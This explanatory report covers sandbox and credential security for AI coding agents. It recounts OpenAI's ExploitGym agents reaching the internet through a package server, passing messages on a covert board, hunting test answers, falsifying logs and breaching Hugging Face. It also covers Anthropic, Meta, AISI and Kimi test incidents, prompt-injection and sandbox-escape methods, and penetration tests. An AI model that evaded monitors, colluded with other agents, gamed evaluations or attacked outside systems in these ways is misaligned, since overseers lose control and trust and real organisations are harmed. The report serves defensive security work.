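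In the Codex case, the platform judged a command by its name. Codex let the agent run a Git command without asking because the command normally just displays information, but some of its options do more. Cohen and colleagues want platforms to judge the whole command, including its options, the folder it runs in, the settings in force and its possible side effects. This is hard to get right, and a sandbox around the command helps when the judgement is wrong. When Commey removed the checks on Git commands and settings, one more attack succeeded. Removing the sandbox around programs let two more through, and removing both let five through.

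Environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts, can also change what a command does without changing its wording. Docker, which makes container software and sandboxes for agents, points to 2020 research showing that these settings could cause a program to run an attacker's code. Few people worried about this because the attacker had to be on the machine already and carry out each step by hand. A coding agent is already on the machine, takes many steps without stopping, and may follow instructions in a file it was asked to read.

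Pillar's fourth rule is to block local services unless the task needs them. These programs run in the background and do work for other programs, sometimes with far more power than those programs have. A sandbox can stop an agent from opening the developer's private files and still let it ask such a service to open them. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns that an agent with access to the computer's Docker service gets administrator-level power over the whole system. Another sandboxing tool, ai-jail, used to connect agents to Docker automatically whenever it was present. According to AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a user reported the problem on 25 July 2026, and the same day the developer released a version that leaves the connection off unless users turn it on.

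Blocking local services can break commit signing, which developers often use to prove who made a change, because a local service may hold the signing key. Apache Magpie's troubleshooting guide explains that signing fails inside the sandbox in one common Linux setup, and that the only setting that restores it gives the sandbox access to all local services at once. If an agent needs Docker, the platform can give it a private copy. The software blog Arrange Act Assert describes a Docker product that runs a separate Docker service inside each agent's microVM, so the agent never uses the one on the host.

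### Google's "hard to exploit"

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity, reasoning that an attacker would need to deceive the developer or rely on the developer trusting a project that contained a prompt injection. Google did not patch the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the news site Neowin. The article also reports Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned project is exactly the everyday risk that coding agents introduce.

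Google has a point that an attack is unlikely, since the developer has to open the wrong project and the agent has to obey the text planted in it. Pillar's report describes demonstrations and no criminal use of any of the seven findings. But developers often open other people's projects, and an agent also reads bug reports, documentation and web pages that anyone may have written. Google's rating also looks low beside INCIBE's score of 8.5 out of 10 for the Cursor settings flaw, which is similar to one of the Antigravity cases. It seems reasonable to fix more urgent flaws first, but leaving these open is harder to justify because protection then depends on the model never being fooled.

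In Commey's test, using the ordinary sandbox along with the list of permitted commands stopped ten attacks that the list alone had missed. So Pillar also overstates its case when it concludes that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs was never sandboxed.

### Where the boundary should lie

A platform can't ban other programs from using any of an agent's files. The booking page consists of files that an agent wrote, and the practice wants its hosting service to run them. A person or an automated system therefore has to decide which files may leave the sandbox and what the programs that use them may do.

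One answer is for a person to review every change before anything outside the sandbox uses it. Commey points out that a test or build script edited by the agent will run the next time the developer builds the software, and no rule can separate harmful edits from harmless ones. A competent reviewer might recognize a harmful edit, but the review has to happen early enough. Many teams review changes only when they add them to the project's permanent history, and by then the code editor may have acted on the new settings. Reviewers also get tired, and the physiotherapist who owns the application can't read the code.

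Another approach is to run helper programs, such as compilers and test runners, under the same limits as the agent. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that confines these helpers to the agent's own working copy of the project. In Commey's design, seven more attacks succeeded when the helpers were exempt from the agent's file rules. Commercial products don't always apply the same limits to everything. Anthropic explains that the built-in sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, covers only shell commands, while the agent's file tools and its connectors to other services run directly on the user's machine. To put everything behind one boundary, users have to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

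Strict limits on helpers interfere with ordinary work. Commey's design completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven complete workflows. For example, it failed on a build that had to start other programs. Some helpers also need more access than the agent has. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) deals with a research program whose compiler must read files that the agent must not see. If the agent can edit the build instructions, it can make the compiler reveal those files, so the build instructions need protection too. Limits on the agent's helpers also don't apply to an editor that the developer started separately.

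A platform can also record which files the agent wrote, as Pillar recommends and its own product does. The record doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but an editor could use it to refuse commands from agent-written settings until a person approves them, and an investigator could use it to trace what happened. It would miss attacks that use files the agent didn't write. According to INCIBE, the settings file in the Cursor case could come from the agent or arrive with a malicious project.

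The remaining option is to keep the agent's working copy off the developer's machine, or at least separate from the real project. Ark, a research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), copies the project to a temporary folder and works only there. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a stricter setup in which the agent can copy the project but cannot write to the original, and a person fetches its work at the end of the day. Anthropic's web version of Claude Code runs on remote machines and sends its Git traffic through a checkpoint that verifies which project and branch the agent is changing. The checkpoint would still let through a harmful change to the correct project and branch.

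A microVM doesn't automatically keep an agent's file changes off the host. Arrange Act Assert notes that Docker's product shares the project folder with the agent by default, so changes appear on the host as the agent makes them. To prevent this, the user has to choose to have the agent work on a separate copy.

Having the agent work on a remote machine is probably the best starting point for most people, because an editor on the developer's computer can't act on files that aren't there yet. It also gives the platform a single place to check what comes back. For the physiotherapist, who never needs the code on a personal computer, it removes most of the problem, though the hosting service will still run whatever the agent wrote. A developer who downloads the work and opens it in an editor faces the original risk again, so files that can start other programs still need review before the editor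 opens them.

Moving files out of a sandbox also needs safeguards. Imperva's *CopyEscape* reports a flaw in Docker's command for copying files out of a container. A malicious container could make the command overwrite files outside the folder the user had chosen. The flaw also affected Docker's sandboxes for agents.

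## Network limits, shared services and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

A sandbox can isolate code from the host but leave its outbound access (the network destinations it can reach) unrestricted. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, notes that code confined in a microVM can still send data out, attack other organisations or use any credentials it finds. Tuttle writes for the hosting company Vercel, which says its own sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default.

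### Four ways to limit outbound access

The strictest limit is to give the sandbox no network connection. A script that counts last month's appointments in a file it already has can run this way. The agent building the physiotherapy practice's booking page needs a connection because it has to download a calendar package.

A list of approved destinations restricts which sites code can contact. Once a developer sets such a list, Cloudflare's sandboxes block every other destination, which is a fail-safe default (Cloudflare, 2026). An approved site is still a risk if strangers can post there or the agent can upload to it. An agent allowed to use GitHub, where programmers publish code, could read a prompt injection there or upload the patient list.

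A filtering proxy sits between the sandbox and the network and checks each request. It can apply finer rules than a list can, such as allowing downloads from a site but refusing uploads. Developers can change the rules in Cloudflare's version while the sandbox is running, so they could cut off network access once the agent has installed its packages. Vercel's filter can also attach a credential to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the code inside never holds the credential (Tuttle, 2026, *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan*).

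In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter in October 2026. The flaw could let an agent pass data through an approved server to an unapproved one. AIR's co-founder said Vercel needed time because it didn't yet know how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment.

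An internal mirror is a server, run by the platform's operator, that supplies copies of public software packages. The sandbox contacts the mirror instead of the public collection, so the operator can control which packages agents install. Many mirrors download a package from the internet the first time someone requests it, so they have the internet connection that the sandbox lacks.

If an agent can get the package mirror to fetch something other than a package, the agent has indirect internet access, even though the sandbox still blocks every direct connection. Any shared service with its own internet connection creates the same risk. An engineer who tests the sandbox by trying to open a website from inside it will see the attempt fail and may wrongly conclude that the agent has no internet access.

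### OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI's environment for testing its models' hacking skills had this weakness. One of the tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its commercial products.

According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, and internet access rules varied by task. The agents got software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own systems. Artifactory could connect to the internet to download packages. Many workloads shared a single Artifactory credential, which evidently let agents write files as well as read them. Artifactory therefore linked the containers to the internet and to one another.

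Two models were involved in the later breach. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, during training, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on documents stored online. It tried to get Artifactory to fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages through Artifactory.

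By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around that time. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert the next day about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't have to stop.

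The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week, until their heavy use made it unavailable late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders discovered an administrator-level break-in. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or see why communication between the agents mattered. The staff who handled the June alert had known about the board, but that information didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart.

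Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

The repair had closed one flaw and removed the shared credential from new workloads, but the sandboxes still depended on a shared server with an internet connection, and the agents found other flaws in that server. They could also create folders on the rebuilt server without a credential, which was enough to start a new message board. Clearing the old board could not undo its effect on the research model, because the model had been partly trained while the board was in use.

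### The breach

On 9 July two agents separately gained administrator control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt as designed, but the agent got out through Artifactory instead.

The agents were looking for ways to cheat on their tests. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents reasoned that solutions might be in datasets on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

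Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters (groups of machines managed together) and copied four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its databases, private network and internal messaging. Along the way they broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud company Modal's platform, but they did not breach the platform itself.

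*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the case with METR, which evaluates AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages.

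Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own research systems. On 19 July, a monitoring alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials started the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

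### Uploaded data as untrusted code

Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets. Some dataset formats can include code, or settings that the processing software treats as code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that used two such features to run code on a processing server. Anyone able to upload a dataset might therefore have been able to run code there.

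Software companies have long faced this problem in the systems that build and test new code, and they usually limit those systems' permissions and network access. cloudmagazin (2026) argues that data-processing systems often lack the same precautions because people think of them as merely handling data. The booking page would have the same problem on a smaller scale if it let patients upload referral letters and the hosting service opened them with software that could run instructions inside a document.

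Running untrusted code was more dangerous because the code could reach powerful credentials. From a single server, the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes one shared credential with full administrator rights. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from one processing job to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Narrower access blocked at least one attempt. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained a server's temporary credential and tried to use it to read the cluster's stored secrets, but the cluster denied the request.

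### Failed controls and their repairs

| Company | Control | Why it failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Block on internet access | It covered direct connections, while Artifactory offered an indirect one | Artifactory removed from the environment; high-risk workloads barred from direct and indirect internet access |
| OpenAI | Separation between agents | Agents in different runs could write to the same server | Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced |
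| OpenAI | Separation from the host | Agents gained control of the machine around their sandbox | MicroVM required for every workload in the environment |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of the models' reasoning | It did not run on these evaluations | Required for tool-using training and evaluation of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so |
| OpenAI | Response to alerts | Staff let the run continue on 27 June | Staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
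| Hugging Face | Safe processing of datasets | Uploaded data could run as code | Both routes closed |
| Hugging Face | Limits on what one server could reach | Credentials on a processing server opened other systems | Credentials replaced, compromised servers rebuilt, stricter rules on what may run in a cluster |
| Hugging Face | Alerting | The attackers spread through several clusters over a weekend | Serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day |

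OpenAI's ban on indirect access addresses the cause most directly. The company is also adding firewalls that a compromised workload can't alter, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and regular tests in which its own models try to break the restrictions. JFrog has fixed the flaws in its product, Artifactory. Willison counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the notes for one Artifactory release.

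The 30-minute rule might have made a large difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials and used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over a machine running Artifactory. Under the new rule, a responder who couldn't dismiss the alert would have had to pause the activity by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets.

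OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors afterwards, when it knew what to look for. A warning is also of little use if the people who receive it decide to let the run continue, as happened after the alert of 27 June.

When Hugging Face staff investigating the breach gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. Analyzing the logs locally also keeps the stolen credentials in them from leaving the company.

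### What METR and Redwood Research examined

Under their agreement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but did not assess how the platform failed. Greenblatt says the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise or OpenAI's planned repairs. The explanation of why OpenAI's controls failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to help check its findings. Hugging Face's separate investigation supports the part of OpenAI's account that concerns Hugging Face's systems.

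The behavioural findings bear on one aspect of the platform, the reliability of its records. Agents tried to alter the logs of what they had done. Greenblatt reports that they changed some logs within their reach but were not seen to change the source of the investigators' transcripts. Keeping that source away from the agents was an effective control. However, agents found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false output of this kind. The cases the investigators saw were obvious tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each one covers.

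According to Axios, researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The breach gives this view some support, since the agents found new flaws after OpenAI had closed the old one. But OpenAI could have foreseen that a package server with an internet connection would link its sandboxes to the internet, whatever flaws the server had.

### Other evaluation incidents that summer

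OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

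Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. In a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question Meta's own containment and monitoring. The question is fair, since a developer that hires an outside tester can still check that the test environment is closed.

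An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) involved no misconfiguration. Pinsent Masons reports that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access for the test and did not tell them what they were forbidden to do online. UK AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

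In the mildest case, the US company Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in what was meant to be a closed environment. The model found that it could reach GitHub and downloaded the test's answers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. It did not try to attack any outside system. Callahan reports that Frontier Security blames the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blames the tester's configuration. Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

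Misconfiguration let the models get online in the Anthropic and Meta cases, and very probably in the Kimi case. In OpenAI's breach, agents had to exploit unknown flaws to get online, and in AISI's, the access was intentional. Misconfiguration doesn't explain why a model attacked real organisations once it was online.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. In a later assessment, it withdrew that judgement and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It now says that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Researchers reran the most worrying case from various points, with changes that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, generally carried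 on attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also says that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Operators can therefore prevent this kind of harm without first deciding how much the model is to blame.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since added a monitor that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. Outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out under close supervision, and should confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes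 when a task is impossible. In their instructions, they should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than assure it that there is no connection.

### How much a second layer adds

A second control helps greatly if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a sandbox's network rules and a separate firewall each fail to stop 1 in 100 attempts to get out. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01).

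Now suppose that in 0.5% of attempts a single cause, such as a stolen administrator password that works on both controls, defeats both at once. In the other 99.5%, each control still fails independently 1% of the time. The chance that both fail is then 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001), which is about 0.0051, or 1 in 196. The shared cause makes a double failure about 50 times more likely and accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

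Adding a third control that the same password can switch off improves the odds only from 1 in 196 to about 1 in 200. Keeping the original two controls and halving the chance of the shared cause to 0.25% improves them to about 1 in 385.

These differences grow when many agents are trying. If 1,200 agents each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one got out would be about 11% if each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and over 99% if each had a 1 in 196 chance. Real attempts are not independent, and sharing can make matters worse. Once one of OpenAI's agents had found a flaw and posted it on the message board, the others could use it without finding it themselves.

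The incidents include examples of shared causes. A single mistake at Irregular exposed tests for both Anthropic and Meta. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so one theft put both a service and its monitoring at risk. Anthropic found a less obvious example when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitors to the same conclusion. Anthropic's separate monitor for blocking actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour.

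OpenAI now places one set of network controls at the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. The extra protection from the second set will depend on whether the two share administrator accounts, software or exemptions for particular tests.

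## Credentials and the authority an agent inherits

The agents that broke into Hugging Face moved from one processing server into whole clusters largely by using credentials they found along the way. A service that receives a credential normally checks who is making the request (authentication) and whether the credential's scope allows it (authorisation). If the physiotherapy practice's agent presents the owner's database password, the database authenticates it as the owner and authorises it to do anything the owner could, including deleting every patient record.

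Neither check tests whether the action is part of the agent's task. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a South Korean lawyer, points out in a news column about AI assistants in companies that a successful login doesn't guarantee that the account is doing work the company has allowed.

### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is the access an agent picks up from its surroundings. It may come from a key in an environment variable, a credential file on disk, a logged-in browser, or an internal network whose services trust every machine on it.

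Goel describes an agent as a combination of a model, its tools, the environment they run in and the authority available there. The danger arises when that authority exceeds what the task needs, because the tools inherit it. For example, a command that lists files runs with the same cloud key as a command that deletes servers.

Three hypothetical deployments show how this can cause harm without any software flaw. In one, a coding agent needs a command shell to run tests, and its container also holds keys for other services. Any command the agent runs can use those keys, including one planted in the project's documentation.

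An agent may be able to start a release pipeline, an automated system that tests and publishes code. The agent's sandbox may contain no credentials, but the pipeline has the credentials for the live service. An agent that can write a script and have the pipeline run it can therefore do things its sandbox was supposed to prevent. Goel calls this privilege amplification.

The last is an assistant that serves a whole company using company-wide credentials. An employee who isn't allowed to open a code repository can ask the assistant to fetch something from it.

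### The confused deputy

That assistant is a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the party making a request and uses it on that party's behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a protected folder. A user who couldn't change the billing file in that folder could name it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler would overwrite it.

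Suppose the physiotherapy practice uses an agent to answer patients' emails and gives it the owner's access to the database. A stranger claiming to be a patient's husband emails to ask for the dates of her appointments. The agent looks them up and sends them. The stranger has no account and couldn't have queried the database directly, but the agent made the query, so the database applied the agent's permissions. A filter for prompt injections probably wouldn't help, since the email contains only a polite question.

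Goel recommends on-behalf-of tokens as one remedy, which let the agent act for a particular user but do no more than that user could do directly. They suit the company assistant, whose users all have accounts with known permissions. They help less when the agent processes text that someone else wrote. If the practice's owner asks for a summary of the morning's emails, the token rightly gives the agent the owner's authority, but instructions planted in one of the emails can exploit it. David C passed on a rule that would cover this case by dropping a model's privileges to the level of whoever wrote the text it is processing. To apply it, the platform has to track who wrote each piece of text the agent has read.

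### A powerful key inside a strong sandbox

Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandbox products for Pillar Security in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* They concluded that a microVM with cloud credentials inside isn't meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials. A hijacked agent doesn't have to escape from either one, because it can send the cloud service an ordinary request with a valid key, and the service will carry it out. The microVM still gives better protection to the host and its other tenants, but it does very little to protect the owner of the cloud account, whose losses depend on what the key permits.

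An agent can also have access to credentials that nobody meant to give it. In Cohen and Fogel's comparison, Cursor let its agent write only in the project's workspace but read the whole file system, which on a developer's computer often includes files containing keys.

Goel's small experiment with GPT-5.1 also measured how much simple protections help. The agent repeated each of the four tests ten times with a protection designed for that test. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading a secret.

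| Test | Protection | Unsafe runs, unprotected | Unsafe runs, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected and protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File task with a command shell available | List of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 and 6 |
| Planted instructions in a project file | Content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Secrets in environment variables | Secrets removed | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
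| Pipeline script that sends out secrets | Policy check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |

Removing the secrets stopped every attack and added 23 seconds of running time. The content filter stopped half the attacks and added almost 54 minutes, because the agent kept retrying. This is a good argument for removing secrets before trying to detect bad instructions. But the result is close to true by definition, since an agent can't read a secret that isn't there. The agent also finished every task without the secrets, so the tasks evidently didn't need them. Many real tasks do need a credential, and Goel leaves those to future research.

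Ten runs per test is also a small sample. A protected agent that misbehaved in 26% of runs would still have ten clean runs in a row about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Chance could explain the drop from four unsafe runs to none, but not the drops from ten to none.

### Two penetration tests

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025. Most earlier research covered open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether proprietary products, which usually go through stricter reviews, have the same weaknesses.

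The first product was an assistant for GitHub projects. When a developer tags a bug report, one or more agents look for the faulty code and suggest a fix. Other agents can then write the change, and a judging step picks the best version for a developer to approve. The testers had the product's code and an infrastructure diagram, and they attacked a copy isolated from real customers. For prompt injection, they assumed the attacker could see only the assistant's output. They considered attackers who could only file bug reports and attackers who could change a connected project's code.

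An attacker only needed to be able to file a bug report. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct, so a false one could lead it to make a harmful fix. An attacker could also hide instructions in text that the assistant read but GitHub's formatted page didn't display, so the developer's approval was a weak safeguard. The assistant had a list of permitted shell commands, but some of them could start other programs, which let the testers take control of the container. The container could connect to the outside world and to cloud storage holding copies of the projects that used the assistant. A stranger's bug report on one project could therefore expose the code of others, because the assistant acted on it with the platform's authority.

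The second product was a service for building chatbots from ready-made tools. The testers checked whether a legitimate customer could get more access than the service meant to give. Two of the tools ran any Python code on the service's machines. The model identified one of the testers' requests as possibly unsafe but carried it out anyway. A debugging page also let customers run code without involving the model. The container that ran the code had no limits on outbound access and very little filtering of system calls. It held certificates and details of internal services. It also kept files from earlier sessions, so one customer might have found another's data.

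The researchers asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team had assumed that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But a user can't meaningfully consent to instructions that the page doesn't show. The developers had also relied on the monitoring in their existing cloud systems. That monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

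Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, finer control over access, checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, and logs of its reasoning as well as its actions. They consider permissions based on roles, such as "developer" or "administrator", too coarse for agents. They recommend instead that permission for each tool call depend on who is asking, who owns the repository, how sensitive the data is and what the current task requires. Such a rule would have addressed the worst problem with the GitHub assistant, since a report about one project would not have given access to another project's files.

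Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and the paper doesn't describe what the developers fixed. To see whether agents had become more secure since 2025, the researchers examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had many layers of protection, but by default its main session ran outside a sandbox with its user's full privileges. In theory, a hijacked agent could switch off these protections by changing OpenClaw's settings. The findings about OpenClaw don't show whether the two original products improved.

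### Giving an agent less authority

A platform can keep the permanent key itself and give the agent a short-lived token when a task starts. The service accepts the token for a limited time, say 15 minutes. After that the agent has to request another, and the platform can refuse if the task is over. A token that leaks into a log will usually have expired before anyone finds it. Until it expires, though, whoever holds it can do anything its scope allows, and software can do a great deal in 15 minutes. A hijacked agent can also keep renewing its token for as long as the task appears to be running.

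Giving each agent its own identity means creating a separate account for it instead of letting it use the owner's login. The service's logs then record which agent did what, and an operator can shut out one agent without disturbing the others. Neither is easy when many workloads share a credential, as they did on OpenAI's package server. But a separate account doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do. If the practice's owner gives the new account administrator rights to get the agent working, the agent could still delete patient records, although the logs would show which agent did it.

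The token's scope sets the limits. A narrow token for the booking page might permit only adding and changing rows in the appointments table of a test database. The database refuses any request outside that scope. Lee advises companies to separate permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send.

This is possible only if the service offers such fine distinctions. Many services make it much easier to create a token for a whole account, which can make a mistake far more damaging, as when an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a software company. Goel notes that narrow scopes also complicate workflows and require extra systems to manage the tokens. Even a well-chosen scope can be misused. For example, an agent that can add appointments can fill the diary with false ones. Permissions that are reasonable separately may also be dangerous together,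 since an agent that can read patient records and send email can email the records to a stranger.

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds credentials for the agent. The agent sends its request without a credential. The broker identifies the sandbox that sent the request and checks the request against the rules for that task. If the rules allow it, the broker adds the credential, forwards the request to the service, and passes the answer back. The agent never has the credential, so planted instructions can't make the agent reveal it, and an attacker can't copy it and keep using it elsewhere after the sandbox shuts down. Vercel's network filter can add credentials in roughly this way.

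A broker hides the key from the agent, but a hijacked agent can still do anything that both the key and the broker's rules permit. If the rules check only a request's destination, the agent can delete the patient table as easily as if it had the password, and the broker itself becomes a confused deputy. The broker is also an attractive target because it may hold the keys of many agents.

These measures work best together. The practice's agent could have its own identity, and a broker could hold a token for it that covers only the test appointments and expires when the session ends. A hijacked agent could still ruin the test appointments, but it could not use that token to reach a real patient's record.

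### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the FBI blames a North Korean group and that North Korea denies it. Binance published its findings on 3 November.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes how attackers used stolen credentials to take money from Binance's wallets. In June, an engineer who worked on the wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team. In September, a fake recruiter got a second engineer to download a malicious coding test onto a work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to access one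 of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it they compromised the machines of two more employees. One was the engineer from June, whose machine held a token for deploying containers. Nine days later, the attackers used the stolen credentials to deploy their own container and run a malicious script, and Binance's wallets began sending them money.

A wallet's private key is the secret that authorises payments from it. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. It said the attackers had gained access to a service container and submitted withdrawals from there. If so, the keys never left Binance's systems, which used them on the attackers' behalf. A credential broker has the same weakness. Short-lived tokens would have helped little at that stage, because 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left five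 wallets within four minutes. A narrower deployment token might have helped, as might a rule requiring a second person to approve any new container with access to the wallets.

Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls. It also replaced the affected devices, retired engineers' credentials and tokens, and strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service. By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance has promised to cover customers' losses.

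People disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. Before Binance published its findings, Lee thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed it. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a similar warning from the commentator Eric Schiffer. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reported that other security experts believed North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. The findings Muncaster describes include no evidence that the attackers used their own AI. The headline of Landymore's (2026) article, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who let AI write their code. That also goes further than the findings,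 which trace the break-ins to a tampered tool and a fake job interview.

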